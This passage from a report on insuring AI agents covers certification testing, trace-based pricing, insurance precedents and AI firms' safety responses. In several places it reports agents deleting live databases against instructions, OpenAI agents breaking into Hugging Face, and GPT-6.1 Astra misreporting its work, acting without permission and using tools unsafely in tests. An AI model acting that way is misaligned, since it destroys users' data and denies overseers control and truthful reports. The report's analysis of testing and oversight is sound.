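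The probability is harder to estimate. Trout and colleagues suggest performance evaluations, in which testers give the agent tasks like those it will do for the customer and count its failures. Two agents built on the same model may fail at very different rates because their instructions, tools and safeguards differ. An evaluation can measure that difference, which an industry average would hide. The evaluation also measures the current version of the agent, while past claims may concern an older one.

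Red-teaming tests how an agent copes with an attacker, so a 5% failure rate there doesn't mean the agent will fail in 5% of ordinary tasks. In chaos testing, engineers deliberately corrupt one part of a system, such as one agent's output, and check whether the other parts contain the damage. Insurers can use standard benchmarks to compare many models, but Trout and colleagues consider these benchmarks less useful for pricing a particular deployment.

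Insurers typically measure exposure by a company's size or revenue. Suppose two banks have the same revenue, but one gives its agent 20,000 tasks a year and the other 2 million. An insurer that looks only at revenue would charge both the same premium. Under the formula, with everything else equal, the first bank would pay $15,000 and the second $1.5 million.

Usage records would let insurers tie premiums to an agent's behaviour. Trout and colleagues want insurers to obtain them from model providers and cloud companies, much as some motor insurers collect driving data from a device in the vehicle. The records could show which model version an agent runs on, whether its filters are on and how often it moves money or changes outside systems. An insurer could then check that a promised approval step was working. Trout and colleagues expect these partnerships to follow a period of labour-intensive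 audits.

### How AIUC-1 certification works

AIUC-1 certification could supply some of these measurements. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for AIUC, compared four AI standards and found that only AIUC-1 required agents to reach specified test scores.

Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes most of the procedure. Sigman works for Schellman, which audits companies against the standard.

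1. The vendor chooses which agent to certify, and AIUC looks for gaps in its policies, documents and safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the live agent for invented facts, data leaks, harmful outputs, unsafe use of tools and weakness to prompt injection.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence.
5. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

The description of the final step comes from AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Limebear's guide *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, published by the certified vendor ElevenLabs, instead says that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate.

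The process usually takes four to eight weeks. The standard has 51 requirements, and which ones apply depends on what the agent can do. The certificate lasts 12 months, but AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. It also updates the standard every quarter.

The score an agent needs to pass is less clear. The hallucination requirement, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, calls for a report on the test methods, findings and fixes, but sets no maximum failure rate. Fin, a company that sells customer service agents, describes in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* how vendors fix the weaknesses found in testing before they receive the certificate. Passing may therefore depend on how a vendor responds to failures as well as on how many there were.

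The vendor receives a report with its test results, which it can give to an insurer. AIUC runs the tests and also sells the insurance, so it already has the results. These accounts describe how a vendor earns the certificate but not how a better score changes the vendor's premium.

If the certificate only determines who can buy a policy, it rewards improvement only up to the pass mark. If an agent had to fail fewer than 1% of its tests to be certified, a vendor whose agent failed 2% would have a strong reason to improve it, but a vendor whose agent failed 0.9% would gain nothing by reaching 0.5%. A premium that kept falling with the failure rate would reward both vendors for improving.

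Whether the results can be trusted also depends on who produces them. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the vendor chooses both the agent and the auditor, while AIUC writes the standard, tests the agent, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, gave inflated ratings to companies that paid them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own business. How much this restrains AIUC depends on what share of those losses it bears and how much it earns from selling certificates and policies.

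In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC warns that relying on a few testing companies could create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests missed a common weakness, every insurer that relied on them would charge too little for it.

### Why clean tests say little about rare errors

Even an honest test may be too short to reveal a rare error. Suppose an agent fails at random in a fraction p of its tasks. Its chance of completing n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does complete them all, the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is approximately:

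3 ÷ number of tests

After 5,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000. That is 60 times the rate in the pricing example, and would raise the premium from $1.5 million to $90 million. No vendor would pay that much, but the insurer couldn't justify the lower price from the tests alone.

By the same rule, a buyer would need 300,000 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. An agent with exactly that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing, so to be likely to pass, the vendor would need a much better agent or a longer test that allowed a few failures.

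Showing that a fix has halved the failure rate is harder still. In 2 million tests, the original agent would fail about 20 times and the improved one about 10 times. An insurer that accepted a 5% risk of seeing an improvement that wasn't there would still have roughly a one in five chance of missing this one. If each test cost $1 to run and check, the tests would cost $2 million, far more than the $750,000 that the vendor would save in a year.

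Current certification tests are much smaller. Limebear reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. If AIUC had divided them evenly, each category would have had about 417 tests, and a perfect result in one would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7 in 1,000. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the automation company UiPath went through more than 2,000 evaluations across several products.

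Tests of this size are good at finding common weaknesses. An agent that fails 1% of tests would almost certainly fail at least once in 417 tests. But many of the tests simulate attacks, so an insurer couldn't use even a precise failure rate to predict how often the agent would fail in ordinary work.

### Testing the dangerous moment

Testers can learn more by recreating the situations in which a rare error is likely. Suppose an agent encounters a login credential that doesn't match in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and responds by deleting something important 1% of the time. It then fails in 1 of every 100,000 tasks overall. If testers put it in that situation 5,000 times, it will fail about 50 times, and a fix that halves the rate will reduce this to about 25. The difference would be easy to see, and the testing would cost far less.

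The insurer would still need usage records to know how often the situation arises in real work, and it would have to know which situations to test. Before the PocketOS deletion, a tester might not have thought to combine a mismatched credential with a powerful token in an unrelated file. Limebear writes that AIUC models its simulations on real incidents, which helps prevent repeats but may miss a new kind of accident.

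An insurer can avoid some of this uncertainty by checking what the agent can do. If the agent's access token can't delete the live database, the insurer doesn't need to estimate how often the agent would try. AIUC-1 includes controls of this kind, such as limiting an agent to approved tools and capping the size of its transactions, but makes human approval for sensitive actions optional.

These controls are easier to verify than the rate of rare failures, so insurers may find them easier to reward. A premium based on them would encourage deployers and vendors to restrict their agents' access. But it would give them little reason to choose a model less likely to attempt something destructive.

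### Updates and practice tests

Test scores, like claims data, can go out of date during the policy year. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board recommends reassessing an agent after significant changes to its model, instructions, tools or permissions.

Suppose the vendor in the pricing example switches to a new model the day after a quarterly test, and the agent then fails ten times as often. Before the next test, the agent will handle about 500,000 tasks and make 50 costly errors instead of five. The insurer will owe $2.5 million in claims but will have charged only $375,000 for those three months.

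The insurer could require a new test before every change of model. But this would also delay updates that make agents safer, and vendors may change models too often to accept it. The insurer could instead allow the change and adjust the premium after the next test, but until then it would bear the risk of an untested model.

Vendors can also tune their agents to an insurer's tests, as they can to a buyer's accuracy targets. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 5,000 tests, and the vendor fixes those 40 problems one by one. The agent now passes all the original tests, but it might still fail 30 of 5,000 new ones. An insurer that repeated the old tests would think the agent no longer failed, when its failure rate had fallen by only a quarter.

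AIUC's procedure carries some of this risk because AIUC helps vendors close gaps before it tests them. This help is useful, and the quarterly updates make the tests harder to memorize. But to set a price, the insurer needs a result from tasks that neither the vendor nor its advisers have seen.

### Pricing from an agent's own logs

An insurer could also study an agent's past work. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose using traces, step-by-step logs of an agent's actions. They call their method trace-economic underwriting.

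Fixed rules sort each action into a type, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting. They then score each action on how hard it is to undo, how much damage it could do, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly the log would link it to a loss. The difficulty of undoing the action multiplies the other scores, so an action that changes nothing scores zero. The score for the whole trace gives 60% of the weight to the average action and 40% to the riskiest ones. The method estimates the expected claim from this score, the terms of the policy, and the value of the customer's data and systems.

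Xu and colleagues work through a coding agent that repairs a program and then updates a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and changing the database without a trial run scores 0.621. The average is 0.070, so the trace scores

0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290

The method converts this into a 22% chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and an extra charge for bad outcomes raises the premium to $12,324. Few companies would pay that for one database update. But the same score can trigger a check before the agent changes the database, which might prevent the loss.

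The 22% comes from the method's default settings, not from a count of real failures. Those settings give even a trace with a risk score of zero a 4.7% chance of failure. An insurer would have to adjust them for each kind of work, using tasks with known results.

In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, a single price for all customers missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices based on traces. Trace-based prices also stopped low-risk customers from subsidizing financial firms. But Xu and colleagues generated the simulated traces from each task's true chance of failure, with a little random noise. The result therefore shows that the method can recover a signal when the traces contain one, but not that real traces contain such a strong signal.

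A test on 5,000 real coding traces suggests the signal is much weaker. If an insurer picked one failed task and one successful task at random, the method would rate the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of logs did so 68% of the time. The failures were unsuccessful coding tasks, most of which would never lead to an insurance claim.

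Xu and colleagues estimate that, on 1,000 real traces, reviewing the riskiest 19% of tasks would reduce the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They used their own rules to estimate the losses and assumed how much of the loss a review would prevent. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right.

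The study also found that accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses unless someone stepped in before the agent acted. This follows from the comparison's design, in which customers couldn't respond to a higher premium by improving their agents. Advocates of insurance rely on that response, so the study doesn't test their main claim.

The method is meant for agents with a fixed job and limited permissions. The more kinds of action an agent can take, the more past traces an insurer needs to price it accurately. Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent with no defined role can't be priced this way.

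### Whether scores predict claims

Trout and colleagues mostly describe how insurers should price agents, not how they do it now. Their examples of discounts for good safeguards come from older markets, up to 25% in cyber insurance and about 40% in nuclear insurance. They recommend similar differences in premiums for AI. They concede that thorough underwriting of agents still takes too much work for many customers, so small companies will probably keep getting standard terms.

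Underwriters may still reward reliability without publishing a discount, for example by offering a better price or a higher limit after reading a vendor's test report. But they would be relying on judgement unless they knew that agents with better test scores led to fewer claims.

Insurers have had little chance to learn how an agent's behaviour relates to losses. Xu and colleagues write that histories of settled claims for AI agents don't yet exist. Trout and colleagues write that insurers will learn from early audits which tests best predict losses.

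An insurer could answer the question by recording each agent's score when its policy began and then counting claims per million tasks. Suppose it covered 100 agents of the size in the pricing example. If the 50 with the worse scores had the failure rate assumed there, and the other 50 had half that rate, the insurer would receive about 1,000 claims for the first group and 500 for the second. Chance would be very unlikely to produce so wide a gap. The insurer would also need to compare agents in similar sectors, account for the size of each claim and record every change of model.

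If the scores predicted claims, insurers could use them to set prices, and a rival that ignored them would lose its best customers. But as with guarantees and choices of model, companies with high scores might have fewer claims because they are more careful in general, so insurers would also need to check whether claims fell at companies that had raised their scores.

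## Whether insurance reduced harm in other industries

AI insurance is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents accidents, so people argue from older markets. Sceptics point to cyber insurance, while advocates point to medicine, cars, electrical goods, factories and nuclear power. In several of these industries accidents fell after insurers got involved, but other things changed too, so insurance may not have been the cause. The best test would compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones, which is hard when nearly everyone buys insurance at the same time.

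### Cyber insurance and its questionnaires

Insurers began selling cyber policies in the 1990s and have mostly judged applicants by their answers to questionnaires. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen tested how well this works, using records from one of the largest American insurance brokers. For each company, Ning had past incidents, questionnaire answers and a security score from an outside firm that scans for weaknesses such as unpatched software. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) summarizes the results.

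Between 2019 and 2022, riskier companies were more likely to buy insurance, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. Insurers chose among applicants mainly by their questionnaire answers, although outside security scores may predict claims better. These scores also made little difference to premiums. Insurers protected themselves mostly by capping how much they would pay.

These results support the sceptics, and they appear in a report from the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. But the results come from a single broker, and the comparison of applicants covers only 2021 and 2022.

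Ning found no sign that companies became less secure after buying insurance. That is reassuring about moral hazard, but it doesn't show that insurance made them more secure. Even a premium discount that accurately reflects lower risk may be too small to change a company's behaviour. Pain and Romanosky point out that saving $10,000 on a premium is unlikely to persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security.

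### The ransomware losses and what followed

Cyber insurers did well at first. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet Trout reports that the industry's loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, was only 32.4% that year. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, caught insurers unprepared. Schwarcz and Wolff write that claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems, but the pandemic can't explain a surge that began in 2019. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could have reduced the losses by requiring multi-factor authentication much earlier.

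Insurers became stricter afterwards. According to Trout, they now agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Many also scan customers' systems continuously. In March 2024, for example, insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to fix it. But scans from outside show only part of a customer's systems.

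These requirements led companies to spend more. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey by the security company Sophos in which 76% of companies had invested in their defences to apply for insurance. Another security company, Delinea, found that 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Sophos and Delinea both sell security products, and neither figure measures how many attacks the spending prevented.

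Some attacks may have moved to other victims. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* reports that criminals are turning to smaller companies, which are usually less resilient than multinationals. If insurance makes one company harder to attack and criminals attack another instead, total harm may not fall. Preventing an AI agent from accidentally deleting one company's database doesn't put another company's database at greater risk, so precautions against agents' mistakes should reduce total harm more than precautions against attacks do.

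Insurers may also struggle to keep their requirements strict. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) cites figures from the rating agency AM Best showing that US cyber insurance prices fell for eight consecutive quarters up to March 2026. The loss ratio rose to 53% in 2025, exceeding 50% for the first time since the ransomware surge. An AM Best analyst told Reinsurance News that the ransomware surge had raised prices immediately, but this time prices were falling faster as losses rose. Trout and colleagues warn that underwriters have less power to insist on good security when insurers compete this hard for customers.

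### Why a low loss ratio doesn't show less harm

Loss ratios depend on prices and policy terms as well as harm, although advocates cite cyber insurers' generally healthy ratios as evidence that the insurers understand the risk. The figures in this table are invented.

| What happens | Customers' total losses | Claims paid | Premiums | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million | 50% |
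| Insurer doubles its prices | $10 million | $5 million | $20 million | 25% |
| Insurer excludes some losses | $10 million | $3 million | $10 million | 30% |
| Customers halve their losses and the insurer halves its prices | $5 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | 50% |

The loss ratio improves in the two cases where customers are no safer and stays the same in the one case where they are safer. Trout accepts that cyber insurers' profits come partly from exclusions and limits on catastrophic losses.

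Cyber insurers have mostly remained profitable while harm has grown. Pain and Romanosky cite an estimate that the median annual loss from cyber incidents rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million over 15 years. Losses might have risen faster without insurance, so this doesn't prove that insurance failed. Trout and colleagues estimate that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, so insurers' accounts leave out most of the damage.

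An overall ratio can also hide differences between customers. Chubb's claims data, reported by Insurance Journal (2026), show that the average claim size stayed stable for small companies but rose sharply for large ones.

Differences between insurers are also hard to interpret. Among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex cyber policies from 2015 to 2017, only about the worst 5% had loss ratios above 100%. Even these insurers rarely exceeded 130%, and they typically recovered within a year or two. Trout takes this as evidence of sound pricing. Luck alone can produce a wide gap between insurers, so the insurers with the lowest loss ratios did not necessarily have the safest customers.

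Suppose 20 equally skilled insurers each collect $10 million in premiums and expect one $5 million claim a year. In a typical year, about seven will have no claims by chance, and one or two will have at least three, for a loss ratio of 150% or more. Good results every year would be stronger evidence of an insurer's skill, but it might have picked safer customers without reducing any customer's risk.

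The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, includes state-level figures for the first time. Researchers could eventually use them to study what happens when one state changes its rules and others don't.

### What a German survey adds

A survey by the German insurer HDI looks more encouraging because it measures companies' losses directly. *German SMEs face lower cyber losses, but risks stay high* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the survey, which covered about 1,100 decision-makers at small and medium-sized businesses, including some self-employed people. The average successful attack cost about €25,000, compared with at least €68,000 in every earlier edition since 2022. Businesses that had taken preventive steps lost 33% less on average than those that hadn't.

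The survey doesn't compare insured businesses with uninsured ones, at least in the results Lagonsin reports. Businesses that take precautions may also be better run in other ways. The fall in the average is less certain than it looks, because only about 35% of respondents, or roughly 385, had been targeted in the previous five years. Fewer would have suffered a successful attack, so a few large losses could change the average considerably.

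In the same survey, 31% of businesses that used cloud services had suffered an interruption after a cyber incident, compared with 14% of the others. Cloud services might cause more interruptions, but a simple comparison can be misleading because businesses that use cloud services may also depend more on computers in general.

Insurers' profits don't show whether insurance reduced harm in Germany either. *Cyber insurance* (2024), based on a survey of insurers by the financial regulator BaFin, found that the market was growing fast but wasn't always profitable. Insurers that set their prices too low can lose money even while their customers become safer.

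### Findings that lawyers kept off paper

Cyber insurers could learn which precautions work by studying attacks on their customers, but the lawyers who manage the response to an attack often stop anyone from writing down what went wrong. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) documents this through 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022.

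After a cyberattack, a company usually hires forensic investigators to find out how the intruder got in. If a lawyer hires them and directs their work, the company may be able to keep their findings from people who sue it. American law protects some communications made to obtain legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and some material prepared for a lawsuit (work-product immunity). Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they had become less confident in this protection after a 2020 ruling about a breach at the bank Capital One. Many concluded that it was safest to have no report at all.

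About half of the 23 lawyers interviewed routinely told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Lawyers also removed recommendations from the reports they allowed, because if an investigator listed nine improvements and the company made only three, a later victim could use the other six as evidence of negligence.

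Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to forbid a report. Insurers keep lists of approved law firms, some of which handle thousands of incidents a year at relatively low rates. These firms may also get simpler cases, so the interviews don't prove that working for insurers made them more secretive.

Insurers almost never saw written findings. They usually got a phone call from the lawyer, and several complained that the information was vague or wrong. One broker described lawyers showing slides but refusing to let insurers photograph them. Insurers put up with this partly because they would also pay for any lawsuit, and partly because they feared losing customers if they demanded more. Staff who priced policies wanted the written findings more than claims staff did.

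Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also heard of exceptions, including a foreign insurer that refused to pay until it received the report. But the incentive to withhold reports or limit their contents remains, since legal advice published on JD Supra in 2026 still warns that sharing a report with insurers can weaken its legal protection, and that technical findings and recommended fixes make a report look less like legal work.

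One advantage of AI agents is that their logs can record each action automatically, before any lawyer is involved, and legal privilege doesn't normally protect records that a business makes in its ordinary work. But the logs wouldn't show why a company had left an access token with broad permissions where an agent could use it, or which fix its engineers recommended afterwards, and a lawyer might keep the company from writing this down.

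### Anaesthesia

American anaesthesia is the most striking success that advocates of insurance cite. Malpractice premiums rose sharply in the 1970s, and in the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project. Insurers opened their files on finished cases, and doctors studied them to learn how patients were harmed. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices received premium discounts of 15% to 25%.

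Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. But that period includes years before the project began, and hospitals also gained safer drugs and monitors that continuously measure the oxygen in a patient's blood. The project may have sped up the adoption of these monitors by showing which injuries better monitoring could have prevented. Claims files can't show how much safer anaesthesia became, because they don't record how many operations went well.

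Trout and colleagues also note that deaths and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%. Safer care could explain the drop, but so could an increase in claims for minor injuries. The project probably helped, but these figures don't show how much of the tenfold improvement it caused.

### Cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American motor insurers fund, crashes cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect the people inside. Buyers can compare the ratings, so manufacturers have a reason to redesign cars that score badly. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and credit the ratings with much of the improvement.

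This is better evidence than the long decline in road deaths, which also reflects seat belts, safer roads and laws against drunk driving. The rollover figure leaves out improvements that prevent cars from overturning. But newer cars also had more airbags, some of which regulators required, so the whole 27% can't be attributed to the ratings.

Some of the strongest evidence that insurers can change customers' behaviour comes from drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Trout cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman which found that safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and that they then became 30% safer still. Unlike the cyber figures, the study separates the effect of selecting safer customers from the effect of making them safer. The deployer of an AI agent might restrict its access or add an approval step to earn a discount, though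 the agent itself wouldn't respond to one.

American car insurance also provides evidence about liability, because some states have no-fault schemes, in which an injured driver's own insurer pays regardless of who caused the crash. Trout reports that comparisons with other states found no conclusive evidence that these schemes increased accidents. Drivers have other reasons to avoid crashes, including their own safety, so the result may not apply to a company whose agent harms strangers.

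### Electrical goods and factories

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was causing a new kind of fire. The laboratory tested products and certified those that met its standards. This is good evidence that competing insurers can pay for a shared standard, but the accounts by Trout and by Trout and colleagues contain no estimate of how many fires the laboratory prevented. Cities were also adopting electrical codes and manufacturers were learning to make safer products, both of which could also have reduced fires.

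Testing works well for a lamp because every copy is the same and doesn't change after it is sold, but an agent can change with every update.

Workers' compensation laws, which most American states adopted in the 1910s, made employers pay for workplace injuries without requiring workers to prove negligence. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945.

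The measured fall began more than a decade after many of the laws, so the connection is uncertain. Machines improved over those years, and the Depression may have reduced injuries by cutting the number of inexperienced workers. States adopted the laws at different times, so comparing early and late adopters would be more convincing than looking at the national trend.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants buy liability insurance from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects each site and can charge more if it finds problems. Its ratings agree fairly well with the government regulator's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Ning found a weaker link for cyber insurers, whose premiums barely followed security scores.

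Plant operators created the institute after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants and share information about incidents. An industry mutual insurer gave discounts to plants that did well. According to Trout, serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than a factor of ten.

Advocates also praise nuclear insurers' early pricing. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once every 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated once every 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies one such accident every four years, compared with one every 200 years under the government's estimate. A later review of actual incidents found that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth.

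However, American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another core meltdown. The insurers' rate implied about ten over that period. Either the premiums included a large margin for uncertainty or the plants became much safer, and the fall in less serious incidents suggests that safety did improve.

It is much harder to say how much of this insurers achieved, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators had their industry's reputation to protect. No group of plants went without insurance or peer inspections, so there is no comparison group. The insurance pool also limits its losses, and its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not substantially higher than in 1957.

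### What the stronger cases have in common

None of these histories proves that insurance alone made an industry safer, but the more convincing ones share several conditions, some of which AI agents meet.

| Condition | Clearest precedent | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Car crashes | Partly: logs can record errors, but outsiders rarely see them |
| Pooled data | Anaesthesia claims | Not yet |
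| Clear liability | Workers' compensation | Partly: clearer for deployers than for vendors and model providers |
| A known fix | Stronger car roofs | Yes for backups and restricted access; no for a model's judgement |
| Slow technology | Nuclear reactors | No |

Clear liability may be the least essential factor. Anaesthesia became safer even though patients still had to prove negligence, perhaps because doctors wanted to avoid deaths whether or not anyone sued. Liability probably matters more when the victims are outsiders.

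Trout and colleagues estimate that developers can build an AI agent, deploy it and learn from its failures in about eight months, compared with ten years for a car and fifty for a nuclear plant. Fixes can therefore spread quickly, but insurers have less time to find out which safeguards prevent claims.

What an insurer can usefully demand depends most on whether a known fix exists. An inspector can check for a separate backup as easily as for a sprinkler, but there is no equivalent yet for a model's judgement. The precedents therefore suggest that insurance is more likely to improve the systems around an agent than the model itself.

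In anaesthesia, cars, electrical goods and nuclear power, a shared body was also largely responsible for finding or spreading the fix. Cyber insurers were slow to cooperate, and several large ones didn't form CyberAcuView, a company to pool their data, until 2021. AI insurers could start sooner because some of their data is less sensitive. As Trout and colleagues point out, a record of how often agents invent facts doesn't help a hacker or identify a customer.

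## What AI companies have changed in response

AI companies have changed their products many times since families began suing over chatbots and insurers began selling cover for agents, but it is hard to show that a lawsuit, an insurer's demand or a customer's contract caused a particular change. Companies rarely cite these as reasons, and a serious incident tends to attract lawyers, journalists and politicians at about the same time.

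### Teenagers and people in distress

The changes that follow lawsuits most closely concern children. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced new safeguards in October 2024, within a day of the Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The safeguards included a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. In December, days after two Texas families sued, the company announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. In October 2025, it said that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November.

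Character.AI can't have built the first safeguards in a day, so it must have started earlier, perhaps because it expected the suit. When it announced the 2025 ban, it cited press reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September, and the day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning them for minors. The lawsuits helped attract this attention, but they may not have been enough by themselves to bring about the ban.

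Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that day that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it launched parental controls on 29 September. In October it reported that in its own tests, an updated model gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. Three weeks before the suit, OpenAI had announced work with doctors on recognizing distress, so the suit may have sped up an existing project.

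A similar sequence happened a year later. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists new protections for teenagers dated 30 October 2026, 16 days after eight state attorneys general sued the company, partly over harm to children. Sixteen days is again very little time to develop something new.

All these cases involve the safety of young people, an issue that angers the public and gives families a claim that courts recognize. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a vendor would redesign an agent because it had cost a business money.

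### Repairs, certificates and promises to buyers

Agent vendors have also made quick repairs after embarrassing failures. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. Within days of Lemkin's complaint on X, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, refunded him and announced that Replit would automatically keep live databases separate from test ones. Railway closed the gap in its deletion rules just as quickly after Crane's post about PocketOS. Both repairs limited the damage an agent could do but did not make the underlying model less likely to issue a destructive command.

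There is less evidence that certification and insurance have led vendors to make changes. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Kvist's argument that insurers can often make vendors take certain steps to get certified, but names no vendor that took one. ElevenLabs and UiPath have since publicized how many tests their agents went through, but those numbers don't show what either company changed, or whether it would have made the change anyway. A vendor could provide much better evidence by publishing the weaknesses AIUC found, the date of each fix, and the agent's scores on unseen tests before and after.

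Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, predicted that companies would adopt stronger safety standards if insurers refused to cover AI. Riedenstein supported this with advice that two industry figures had given companies, such as keeping people in control of high-impact decisions. The advice describes how companies could prepare for insurance exclusions, but it isn't evidence of how many did.

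The best-documented change that an AI company has made in response to buyers involves copyright. According to Goldman, Nat Friedman, who used to run GitHub, found that customers were wary of its coding assistant, Copilot, because of intellectual property risks. In September 2023 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, said it was responding to customers' concerns by promising to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products, provided they used the products' built-in filters. Microsoft then had a reason to improve those filters, since it would pay if they failed. Advocates of liability hope for a similar effect, though this promise covers copyright and not an agent's destructive errors.

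### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to find out. It then paused the training of new models for two weeks, monitored its agents more closely and isolated its test environments better.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. This is the most direct sign of a change in spending, but Heath gives no amount. OpenAI said the pause was a response to the breach. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

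A month later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (The Wall Street Journal, 28 September). In tests, the model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

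It was worse on both counts than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. OpenAI had reported that in a simulation using more than 54,000 Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave those test results as the reason, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work to users (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Jain also said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside the company and after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Neither these statements nor the one in *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) mentions a lawsuit, an insurer or a customer's contract, though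 a company that feared lawsuits would have little reason to say so.

OpenAI may have had other motives. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links the company's growing caution that month to resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was so short of computing power. That shortage would have made another popular release harder to support.

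Reputation could have mattered too. OpenAI had called GPT-6 "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, and a less honest successor would have undermined that marketing claim.

In the short run, commercial pressure favoured releasing Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that users were promising to switch to Anthropic, that investors seemed to dislike talk of safety problems, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. For these reasons, Jackson thinks the decision to scrap the model was unlikely to be a publicity stunt. The delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

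A comparison with Anthropic also counts against a purely legal explanation. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were subject to American liability law and preparing to go public, yet only OpenAI slowed down. The breach and OpenAI's own test results explain the difference better than liability does.

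### What Anthropic told investors

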